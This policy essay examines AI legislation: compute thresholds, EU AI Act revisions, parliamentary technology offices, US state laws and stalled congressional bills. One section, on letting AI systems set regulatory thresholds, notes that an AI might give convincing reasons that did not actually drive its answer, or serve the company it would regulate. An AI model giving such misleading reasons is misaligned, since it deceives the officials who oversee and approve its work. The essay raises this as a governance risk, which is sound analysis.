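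Both laws in force could lead an agency to move its threshold in the wrong direction. California's department must keep the definition on models "at the frontier", and the EU's threshold is supposed to reflect the state of the art. If the leading companies train with more computation each year, an agency could follow either instruction by raising the threshold. Meanwhile, the computation needed to produce the dangerous skill keeps falling, so a threshold meant to catch it would have to fall too. Legislators therefore need to decide whether to cover the most advanced models of the day or any model with a particular skill. In an American bill, a clause for the second purpose might read: "more than 10^25 operations, or a lower number that the Secretary sets by regulation, if the Secretary finds that models below the current number can carry out the attacks listed in this section."

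### Review dates and expiry dates

A review clause requires someone to look at the law again. *Article 112* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether to amend the Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, and to evaluate the Act more widely by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission didn't adopt its first yearly report until 2026, so even a mandatory review can come late. The yearly review doesn't cover the computing threshold. If the threshold had to wait four years for a review, the skill would by then take only 6.25 × 10^23 operations, a sixteenth of the original number.

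An expiry date is stronger because the law ends unless legislators act. That forces a vote, but it also favours whoever wants the law to end. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, then let the ban lapse in 2004. A president who opposed an AI law could end it by vetoing its renewal. In the worked example, a five-year expiry date would leave the threshold wrong for five years and might then remove the safety duties as well.

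The EU avoids this by putting the time limit on the Commission's power to change the threshold. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, that power runs for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Either body can also revoke the power at any time. A US drafter could attach an expiry date to the number alone, so that the threshold dropped to a tenth of its value after three years unless the agency justified keeping it. In the example, a threshold of 10^24 would cover the model trained with 1.25 × 10^24 operations.

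### Duties triggered by a test or an incident

Legislators can also tie duties to what a model does. In the EU, exceeding the computation threshold only creates a presumption that a model is covered. A model with "high impact capabilities" is covered however little computation its training used, and the Commission can designate an equivalent model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission could designate the model trained with 1.25 × 10^24 operations without changing the threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can also try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

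A capability trigger follows the danger more closely than a computing threshold does, but somebody has to test the model first. If hundreds of developers can afford to train such a model, the agency may not know whose models to test. A developer also can't be sure before training which duties will apply.

An incident provides clearer evidence, but only after something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. But only developers that have crossed the 10^26 threshold count as frontier developers. If the company that trained the cheap model in the example had no larger models, it would not have to report the model's first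 break-in. Legislators could close this gap by applying the reporting duty to any company whose model causes a listed incident, and using the threshold only for more expensive duties such as testing before release.

### Putting a deadline on the vote

California's yearly recommendations may fail because the legislature never votes on them. Congress has sometimes bound itself to vote, or made inaction count as consent. Since the 1970s, it has often guaranteed trade agreements a vote without amendments. Under a 1990 law, a commission sent the president a list of military bases to close, which the president could accept or reject only as a whole. If the president accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a joint resolution against the whole list within 45 days. Congress never blocked a list, probably in part because members could blame the commission for closures in their own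 districts.

An AI law could use either model. Under the first, an agency would recommend a new threshold each January, and both chambers would have to vote on it within 60 days, without amendments or a filibuster. At the assumed rate, the computation needed would fall by only about a tenth in those 60 days. The president would still have to sign the change, and either chamber could vote to set aside its own rules for this procedure.

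Under the second option, the agency's threshold would take effect unless Congress passed a law against it. This is faster, but it gives Congress less control than the European Parliament has. The Parliament can block the Commission's threshold on its own, but after *Chadha* Congress would need to pass a law, which the president could veto to protect a threshold set by the president's own officials.

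### How the EU revised its own law in 2026

In July 2026 the EU made what Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes as the first formal set of changes to the AI Act. Legislators postponed the rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they postponed the rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

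The Act sets general requirements, and technical standards tell companies how to meet them. The rules were postponed because the bodies that write these standards were late, as were many of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. Delegating the details can therefore delay a law as well as keep it current.

The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) had proposed a different solution. The duties would start six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support was ready, and no later than the same two dates in 2027 and 2028. This trigger could have brought the duties in earlier if the standards were ready on time. But companies would not have known the date in advance, and the Commission would have controlled it. The final law kept the two dates and dropped the trigger.

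The revision took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), legislators separated the AI amendments from a wider package on digital law so they could finish before August. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the changes entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Finland had warned, in comments collected by the Council of the EU, that extra provisions such as new bans could push adoption too close to August. The legislators still added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which applied from 2 December 2026.

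This is good evidence that a legislature can revise an AI law quickly when a deadline threatens companies with duties they don't yet know how to meet. No one faces such pressure when a threshold has become too high. The speed also had a drawback, since the Commission prepared no impact assessment. It said the changes were technical, although it estimated that they could save at least €297 million.

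The legislature's postponement will also create a small case of entrenchment by leaving more systems outside the rules for good. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that starts selling hiring software in mid-2027 can therefore keep selling the same version without complying, which it could not have done under the original date.

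### Who answers for delegated rules?

The main objection to broad delegation is that it moves lawmaking away from people whom voters can remove. Unelected officials would decide which models need a licence, and those decisions affect companies, workers and national security. These officials may also know much more than the legislators who oversee them, and may come to share the views of the industry they deal with every day.

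A recent Supreme Court decision makes this objection more serious for Congress. According to Caputo, the Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that Congress could no longer rely on a 1935 precedent to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Congress could previously give a sensitive power to a commission that was partly independent of the White House. If the new Democratic majorities now delegate the power to block AI models, President Trump will probably be able to dismiss whoever holds it.

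One answer comes from administrative law, the body of law that controls agencies. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) starts from the observation that legislatures have long supervised agencies that know more than they do. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The agency has to answer public comments and give its real reasons, and a court that doesn't know the right answer can still check whether the agency considered the evidence. Voters can still hold members of Congress responsible for the principle, and members can cut the agency's budget or take back the power they gave it.

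This reply works better for thresholds than for decisions about individual models. A company or a university can challenge a proposed number before it takes effect, but an official who quietly delays one company's release may leave nothing for a court to review. The procedures are also slow. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to revise its soot limit under them, and in the worked example the computation needed falls by seven-eighths in that time. Congress could set a shorter timetable for changing a threshold within a range it had already approved, and keep the full procedure for new duties.

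### Could an AI system set the rules?

An AI system could work much faster. It might read new research each week, estimate how much computation a dangerous skill now takes, and propose a new threshold with reasons. Caputo (2025), writing about both government and AI companies' own safety decisions, asks when people could safely delegate such work. The paper treats AI systems much as administrative law treats agencies, as delegates that may be more capable than their overseers and may pursue aims their overseers didn't choose.

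Caputo thinks people could delegate to an AI system much of the technical work of setting thresholds for when a company must run a full safety evaluation. The system would need a clear principle to follow and would have to give reasons and answer public comments. An accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result. Caputo suggests that people should design the most serious risk thresholds themselves or closely direct the AI that does. The distinction is sensible. If an AI system sets the threshold for testing too low, some companies run unnecessary tests, and an official can correct the number. But deciding how great a risk of mass death the public should accept is a political choice, even if an AI system calculates the risk well.

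The comparison with agencies has limits. An AI system can give convincing reasons that did not determine its answer. Caputo is hopeful that researchers who study models' internal workings, or monitor their written reasoning, will eventually understand AI decisions better than anyone can understand an official's, but describes the analysis as preliminary. The system might also come from a company that the threshold would bind. An official who can't follow the calculation may approve whatever the system proposes, which would satisfy the requirement for human approval without giving anyone real control.

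An agency that replaces the model behind its rules may change the rules without editing their text. In the later article, Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would require a new public process for any update that amounts to amending a rule. Legislators would have to define how large a change counts, or delegate that definition to the agency as well.

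## What have other parliaments and US states built?

Legislators who delegate AI rules to an agency still need their own advisers to judge the results. Several European parliaments set up technology offices while Congress still had one, and kept them after Congress closed its own in 1995. Most US state legislatures have nothing similar, yet together they pass more than a hundred AI laws a year.

### Germany's technology office

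The Bundestag, Germany's main chamber of parliament, gets technical studies from the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB). TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag* dates members' first motion for such an office to April 1973, six months after the US Congress passed the law creating its own. The Bundestag did not agree to one until 1989, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology offices.

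An outside institute runs TAB under a contract with the Bundestag. Rule 56a of the Bundestag's rules of procedure puts the research committee in charge of technology assessment and lets it hire a scientific institution to do the work. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and its predecessor have run TAB since 1990. The institute won the current five-year contract, which ends in August 2028, after a call for bids. The Bundestag (2025) explains in its handbook that it chose an outside institute partly to reduce the risk of party influence. India Education Diary's *Karlsruhe Institute of Technology To Support The Bundestag For Another Five Years*, a reprint of the institute's announcement, reports that TAB has a budget of about €2.6 million a year and a team of ten researchers.

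Any committee or parliamentary group (the members of one party, or of allied parties) can propose a study. According to TAB's *Working method*, TAB then advises on whether the study is feasible. A panel with one member from each parliamentary group chooses subjects by consensus, and the research committee makes the final decision. During the project, TAB asks the committee to commission papers from outside experts and discusses interim results at workshops in the Bundestag. The panel reviews the final report and recommends whether the committee should approve it for publication as an official parliamentary paper. Neither the Bundestag nor the institute can give TAB's staff instructions about their work for parliament.

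The consensus rule makes it awkward for a party to dismiss a study it agreed to, but it lets one party keep a subject off the list. The finished reports reach the committees that write laws. By the Bundestag's count, committees other than the research committee took the lead on 8 of the 13 reports that members considered between 2017 and March 2022.

TAB can also work quickly. On 21 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, it published Albrecht's *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (2023), which explained how language models work, what people might use them for and what effects they might have. Five days later the research committee questioned outside experts at a televised session, using the paper as the basis for debate, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2024). OTA's full assessments took far longer, but Albrecht's was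 a background paper, and OTA wrote those too.

The paper is documented to have led to the hearing, but there is no documented link between it and any German law or Germany's position on the EU's AI Act.

### Britain, the European Parliament and Finland

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) serves both chambers. It began in 1989 with money from outside donors. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001, after members had had years to see whether they would use it. A board of members and outside experts oversees which subjects it covers.

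POST is best known for its four-page briefings, which a backbench member can read in half an hour. Most OTA reports took longer to read. For each briefing, an adviser or a doctoral student on a three-month fellowship interviews researchers, companies and officials, writes a draft and sends it to outside reviewers. The briefings don't recommend policies. POST published an explainer on AI in December 2023 and a briefing on AI's policy implications a month later. There is no documented case of a POST briefing changing an AI law or government policy.

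The European Parliament has a Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, usually called STOA, whose 27 members come mainly from the committees that write laws. The panel chooses what to study, and a unit in the Parliament's research service manages the studies, often hiring universities or research institutes to carry them out. Unlike POST's briefings, the studies usually set out policy options.

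The panel's 2021 study of deepfakes suggested putting legal duties on the companies that provide the technology. The Commission's draft AI Act, published a few months earlier, would have required disclosure only from the people who used AI to make deepfakes. The final Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. That resembles the study's advice, but many others wanted labelling too, so the study may have made no difference.

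Finland's Committee for the Future is a standing committee of 17 members of parliament. Once each four-year term, the government sends parliament a report on Finland's long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It also commissions studies, including two rankings of 100 emerging technologies, and advises other committees, but it doesn't normally handle bills. At a hearing in 2021, it questioned chatbots built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, about poverty and jobs. Neither that hearing nor the committee's studies have had a documented effect on Finnish AI law.

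All three bodies have small staffs. Their parliaments pay for them along with other parliamentary services, so their full costs are hard to compare with TAB's.

| | Germany | United Kingdom | European Parliament | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Rule of procedure and a contract | Office shared by two chambers | Panel of members | Standing committee |
| Who chooses subjects | All parliamentary groups by consensus, then the research committee | Board of members and outside experts | 27 members | 17 members |
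| Who does the research | Outside institute with ten researchers | Advisers and doctoral students | Research service and contractors | Outside experts and a small secretariat |
| Money | About €2.6 million a year | Budgets of both chambers | Parliament's budget | Parliament's budget |
| Power over bills | None | None | None | Can advise other committees |
| Documented effect on AI law or policy | A hearing, but no law | None | One possible influence | None |

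TAB, POST and STOA can't summon a company or make a government release a document, so members have to seek such evidence through their committees. Finland's body is a committee, and section 47 of the Finnish constitution requires ministers to give it the documents it needs.

### Advisers who work for the government

Britain's AI Security Institute, often mentioned alongside these bodies, belongs to the government's science and technology department. It has far more technical staff than POST and can test advanced models, but a member of Parliament can't order a test, and a minister decides what the institute works on. If the minister wants to reassure Parliament about a model, the members who most need a second opinion can't get one from the institute. The department also brings in people from industry on year-long secondments.

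Canada's expert groups advise the government as well. Transformer describes one with about a dozen members who regularly share their knowledge with policymakers.

### How 33 parliaments talk about AI and work

Advice on AI matters only if legislators take up the subject. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) measured how much they discuss it, using 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026.

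A search using word lists in many languages found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI or automation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified them without being given the speaker's party, and identified 5,317 that connected AI with work. It also recorded whether each speaker saw a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker wanted. A human coder checked 538 speeches and agreed with the model on 97.8% of them about whether they concerned AI and work. A second coder checked 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty and agreed with the model on 85.8%.

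AI's share of all speeches rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. The share of AI speeches that dealt with work grew faster, from 18% to almost 34%, but only about one in 170 of all speeches dealt with AI and work in 2026. Members in Taiwan and Singapore gave the subject the most attention.

Parties discussed AI and work about equally often, but their views differed greatly. Among speakers who took a clear view, about 90% of those from the radical left described AI as a threat to workers, while between 80% and 86% of those from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. A speech could count as both. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally. The radical right's enthusiasm is surprising because other research has found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for such parties.

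| Response | Share of responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Help firms and governments adopt AI, or invest in it | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict it | 21.8% |
| Train workers | 20.6% |
| Compensate people who lose out | 2.3% |

Copyright and the protection of creative work and the media, which have little to do with offices or factories, made up 36% of the discussion about regulation. Human oversight and algorithms that manage workers made up 13%.

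Speakers in Germany and the United States both leaned strongly towards describing AI as an opportunity, although the Bundestag has a separate technology office and Congress does not. Chueri and Törnberg did not test whether such offices affect debate, and their data would make that difficult. They collected speeches from full sittings, mostly of lower chambers, whereas technology offices do much of their work with committees. A parliament can also debate AI often without passing a law on it.

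### State legislatures: many bills, fewer laws

US state legislatures are at the other extreme. Transformer counts 1,346 AI bills in 48 states for 2026. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from a startup advocacy group, counts more than 1,500 in 45 states. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites a tracker that had found over 800 in 44 states and Washington, D.C., by March. The totals differ because the counts end on different dates and probably use different definitions of an AI bill.

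The figure of 48 states is also hard to match with the legislative calendar. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only every two years. Those sessions fall in odd-numbered years, which leaves 46 states with regular sessions in 2026. Transformer's count may therefore include special sessions or bills that members filed early for 2027.

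Twenty-nine states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). By the same date in 2025, 39 states had enacted 121, and the total reached 159 by the end of that year. The final figure for 2026 will also be higher. After 1 July, California's legislature passed another set of AI bills, and Governor Newsom had signed several by mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). One bill then awaiting his decision would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone.

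Dividing Brennen's 109 laws by Transformer's 1,346 bills gives an enactment rate of about 8%, but a low rate doesn't prove that a legislature is weak. Members often introduce several versions of the same idea, or file a bill mainly to show that they care about a subject. FiscalNote's *2026 States Session Recap Report* (2026) finds that Arkansas enacted 176 of the 182 bills introduced there on all subjects in 2026, largely because its even-year sessions deal mostly with budgets. New Jersey introduced more bills than any other state and had enacted 280 by mid-August.

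### Why state legislatures copy

Many state legislators have little time to study a bill. Florida's regular session lasts 60 days and Utah's 45. The Texas legislature meets for 140 days every two years, so a bill that fails there in May 2027 can't normally return until January 2029. A committee might have one afternoon to hear from engineers, consumer groups and companies about a definition that will stay in force for at least two years.

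Many members also have other jobs. New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year. The National Conference of State Legislatures estimates that members of the most part-time legislatures spend a little over half the hours of a full-time job on legislative work. Those legislatures average about 160 staff, compared with 1,250 in full-time legislatures, so a single aide may cover AI as well as water rights and school buses.

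Copying is a sensible response to these limits. A 2019 investigation by *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity found that legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely from model legislation over eight years. More than 2,100 became law. Industry groups and advocacy organizations had written the model bills, and some sponsors didn't know where their text came from.

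States also copy each other, which is often more useful. In 2025, California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, requiring warnings that the chatbot is not human and measures to address self-harm. States enacted 14 more in the first half of 2026, most of which built on those two. Republican-controlled states passed more of the 14 than Democratic-controlled states did. Illinois legislators adopted the California and New York approach to frontier models and added yearly outside audits, while Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections.

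But states can copy a law before anyone knows if it works. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill the next year, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado replaced its law with a much narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect. The trade association CCIA (2026) objects that differing state laws raise companies' costs. Copying reduces that problem but gives whoever drafts the first law a great deal of influence.

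### What North Carolina managed to carry out

In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) found in North Carolina that passing a law or publishing a plan is only the start. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, which advises the executive branch, and read 49 documents from 19 states. Five of the interviews took place before the council published an AI roadmap in July 2026, and four took place afterwards.

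The executive moved first on measures it could order by itself. Agencies must now list and monitor their AI systems, which existing offices can do as part of their normal reporting. People refused benefits by the state have gained much less. State policy directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but expressly creates no enforceable right. The roadmap recommends disclosing the use of AI in benefits cases by March 2027. Claimants can already appeal through the ordinary process, but those who don't know AI was involved have little reason to question its role.

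Council members gave limited capacity as one of the main reasons for this order of events. A complaints process needs new staff and legal standards, which a list of systems does not. One member said some commitments moved slowly because they would take "too much effort and human capacity" from the people responsible. Another said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." All 25 recommendations in the roadmap have an owner and a completion date, but the state is supposed to pay for them by reallocating existing funds.

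Limited time also shaped what the council looked for. Members asked what other states had tried, and several states' reports include the same tools, such as the inventories that Oklahoma and Texas both proposed. Vermont's task force had recorded years earlier that it didn't have time to work out which AI applications agencies should use.

Stronger rights depend on the legislature. In spring 2025, North Carolina legislators introduced one bill that would let victims of deepfakes sue and another that would require AI developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. In September 2026 both bills were still in committee, and neither had lost a vote.

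The interviews are better evidence about carrying out policy than about making law, since the council isn't part of the legislature. Council members also had a reason to blame slow progress on a lack of staff. Gaikwad and colleagues accept that the politics of economic growth and industry influence may also have contributed. One member heard more from vendors than from constituents.

### What Congress could copy

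Congress could copy the German contract fairly easily. It has already hired an outside academy to study its need for science advice, and a House or joint committee could use a similar contract to commission assessments. A five-year term would give Congress a natural date to review the work. At the German price, the contract would cost about a seventh of the $20 million the coalition wants for reopening OTA.

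The size of the German office depends more on parliamentary government. Ministries draft most of Germany's important bills, so ten researchers can concentrate on a few large questions. Members of Congress write many more of their own bills and would want help wording them. The consensus rule would also work differently in Congress, giving each of the two parties a veto over every study. OTA's evenly divided board came close to that arrangement and still approved hundreds of studies, but the parties were less hostile then.

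POST's short briefings could work in almost any legislature. They would suit the quick questions that H.R. 10946 would let every member ask, and outside review would catch some of the mistakes that come from working fast. Donors paid for POST at first, an arrangement that would be harder to repeat in Washington, where critics already object to donor-funded AI fellows.

The United States has an exchange of reports similar to Finland's. Since 1946 the president has had to send Congress a yearly economic report, and the Joint Economic Committee has had to respond to it. Congress could pass a similar statute requiring a yearly report on advanced AI, including which models the government had restricted and why. But a president can ignore the committee's response and stay in office, while a Finnish government has a strong reason to take parliament's reply seriously because it can fall if it loses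 parliament's confidence.

The lesson from North Carolina applies under any system of government. If Congress told agencies to list their AI systems and handle complaints about them, but provided no new money, the lists would probably appear first. Agencies would find it much harder to postpone handling complaints if Congress also funded staff to investigate them and created a right to sue agencies that ignored them.

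## Why do calls to govern AI so often come without legislative text?

State legislatures kept passing AI laws in 2026, while members of the US House argued in September about whether to stay in Washington long enough to vote on an AI bill.

### What the September calls named

On 13 September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said on television that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" and take "decisive action now so that we can slow down" AI development. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had just warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the remarks reported in ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026), Jeffries didn't name a bill or explain how Congress would slow development. Congress could license new models, limit the computing power companies use, or temporarily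 ban some research, but each would need a different statute.

Three days later, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. An early copy of their letter, quoted by Solender (2026) in *Scoop*, listed two bills as examples. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require AI systems to keep a way for people to slow them or shut them down. The FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would set national rules for developers of the most advanced models. But the letter added "or any other variants", so a member could sign it without endorsing either text. "Reasonable minds may disagree about precisely how Congress should regulate" AI, the Democrats wrote, but not about whether Congress must act (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*,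 2026). Johnson signalled that the recess would go ahead, according to Stan (2026) in *Action, not vacation*.

Jeffries had cited AI company chiefs in support of slowing down. Their most specific request that summer came in June, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA, as The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress About AI* describes. That request is specific enough to turn into legislative text, but it would regulate companies that sell DNA rather than AI companies.

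They were vaguer about their own industry. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes their request that Washington "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, which means the mechanism still had to be invented. The same month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier of AI agreed on third-party testing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A statute would also have to specify who does the testing and what happens to a model that fails.

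People who know how to write AI laws also make broad calls. On 3 September, sponsors whose frontier AI laws had already passed in New York, Illinois and California issued a joint statement to put public pressure on companies, in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026).

### Aides who get a wish instead of a policy

The simplest explanation for a call without legislative text is that nobody in the legislator's office knows what to ask for. Samuel Hammond described to Transformer aides who had been told only to "do something on AI". Such aides have no policy to give the House's drafting lawyers, but their office can still issue a statement the same afternoon.

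This is one person's account of his conversations, and his employer trains such aides. But the account fits the authorship of AI bills fairly well. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI, and Lieu studied computer science. Besides the two bills in the September letter, Steptoe lists Lieu's bill on AI fraud and Obernolte's on whistleblowers at AI companies. In April the two introduced a bill that combines over 20 bipartisan proposals (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership*, 2026). They also ran the House AI task force in 2024, though, and the contacts and staff time it gave them, which most members never had, may matter more than their degrees.

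### Statements that pay off without a law

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew asked how members of Congress would behave if they cared only about re-election. He expected them to advertise their names, claim credit for benefits, and take positions. Voters reward a member for taking a position, whether or not anything follows from it. "The position itself is the political commodity," Mayhew wrote. A member who demands urgent action on AI therefore benefits right away. Publishing a 40-page bill gives opponents something to attack, and voters may not learn for years whether the law works.

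In August, The Next Web listed eight things politicians had done in response to a series of AI incidents. Five were letters from members of Congress, and one was a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta telling them to pause development, but a senator has no power to order that.

But introducing a bill is also an easy way to take a position, so Mayhew's theory predicts many bills as well as many speeches. It better explains why bills fail to advance than why nobody writes them.

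It also treats the September letter a little unfairly. House Democrats were in the minority and could not schedule a vote. They could have tried to force a bill to the floor with a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures, so they would have needed some Republicans. Asking the Speaker was one of the few things they could do alone. Jeffries is likely to become Speaker in January, and a call to "act urgently" will be much weaker coming from someone who can schedule the vote himself.

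### Details that split supporters

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before anyone introduces it as a bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their argument that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". The draft was nearly 270 pages long, and it shows how publishing legislative text affects a coalition.

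The three co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer, rejected the draft the same day, writing in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Industry, civil society and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which still judged the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

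Much of the fight concerned preemption. For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. A bipartisan group of 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) opposed this. In a letter described in Office of Sen. Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, they warned that companies would use the clause in court against laws it was never meant to cover. The sponsors could have deleted the clause, but they would probably have lost other supporters, because a single national rule is the main thing the draft offers companies in return for audits and incident reports.

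They revised the frontier rules instead and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Scott Peters, a Democrat who had backed the draft in order to get a better bill, thought the process had worked and praised it in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* is more mixed. The advocacy group still disliked the preemption and complained that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting violations. The June draft had included protection for whistleblowers, which the revision dropped.

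Lieu rejected the draft in June, then helped lead a letter in September that named its successor among the bills deserving a vote. The two positions are consistent, since a member can want a vote on a bill and still want to change it. But he and Trahan could both sign the letter only because it didn't commit either of them to the other's text.

### Risks that are hard to measure

Anyone drafting a bill on "dangerous models" has to pick a number or a test to measure the danger, which a politician using the phrase in a speech doesn't have to do.

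The trigger for coverage changed even between the two versions of the same proposal. The June version placed most duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Seven weeks later, Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin praised the FRONTIER Act for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments". Research spending may be the better test, because a company can build a powerful model before it sells anything. But both measure a company's size, and a small firm with a dangerous model could fall below either threshold.

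The June draft gave the harder judgment to auditors, licensed private organizations that would assess whether a company's safety plan reaches "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Critics can fairly ask how an auditor would know, and poor measurement does make the text easier to attack. But the draft shows that drafters can delegate the question and write a bill before the science is settled.

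### Bills that cross committee boundaries

A legislator can call for AI rules in a speech without going through any committee, but a broad AI bill has to get past several. The Great American AI Act had rules for AI developers, penalties for fraud, notices for workers who lose jobs to AI, and grants for cybersecurity. In the House, those subjects belong to at least four committees.

The sponsors may have split off the frontier rules because of committee boundaries, although complaints about the rest of the draft could also explain the decision. But committee boundaries are a weak explanation for missing text, since Obernolte and Trahan wrote a full draft anyway, and Obernolte and Lieu had introduced another broad package in April. The boundaries seem to matter more after a bill exists.

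### Who pays for drafting

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued in a series of essays in 2025 that researchers had produced many sensible ideas, but hardly anyone had the job of turning them into bills, finding sponsors and visiting legislators' offices until the bills advanced. He called such ideas "orphaned policies". He estimated that about three people were doing research on US AI governance for every one doing advocacy, and thought the ratio was backwards.

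Funding is a plausible explanation. A think tank's report can end with "Congress should consider mandatory incident reporting" because the funder paid only for a report. Private foundations in the United States also face heavy taxes if they pay for lobbying on specific legislation, but they can fund nonpartisan research without incurring those taxes. A cautious foundation will therefore prefer to fund a paper about liability rather than a campaign for a liability bill.

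There are good reasons to doubt Green-Lowe's argument. He was appealing for donations to an advocacy group that was running out of money, so he had an interest in the conclusion. A funder could also reply that early research prevents bad laws, and that a badly drafted bill can discredit a good idea. His own group's experience also suggests that a lack of drafting is not the main obstacle. It had published a complete model bill in 2024 that would have created a new federal agency and required permits for high-risk systems, but Congress never came close to passing it.

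AI companies have money to draft legislation. In 2026, their lobbyists were circulating their own text on when the government may block a model. If there is a shortage of drafters, it is therefore among those who don't work for the companies.

### Is the text missing, or the votes?

Legislative text already exists for many AI subjects. In the two parts of Steptoe's May 2026 list that cover consumer protection and restrictions on companies, 37 of the 39 bills had not moved past introduction. Most of these bills deal with deepfakes, chatbots, prices or China rather than the most capable models. But over the summer, 11 AI bills cleared committee in the House, including one with provisions on transparency, incident reporting and outside audits for developers of advanced AI. None had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

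The Great American AI Act covers nearly every item on the checklist for legislative content. The table uses the sponsors' own outline, the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Element | Rules for frontier developers in the June draft |
|---|---|
| Who is bound | Frontier developers, with most duties on those with over $500 million in revenue |
| Duty | Publish and follow a safety plan, publish a report on each new model, report incidents, hire a licensed auditor |
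| Trigger | Release of a new model, or a critical safety incident |
| Enforcer | Federal and state attorneys general can seek court orders, and fines can reach $1 million a day |
| Money | $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, from 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
| Start date | None in the summary |
| Review or end date | Preemption ends after three years, with no end date given for the duties |

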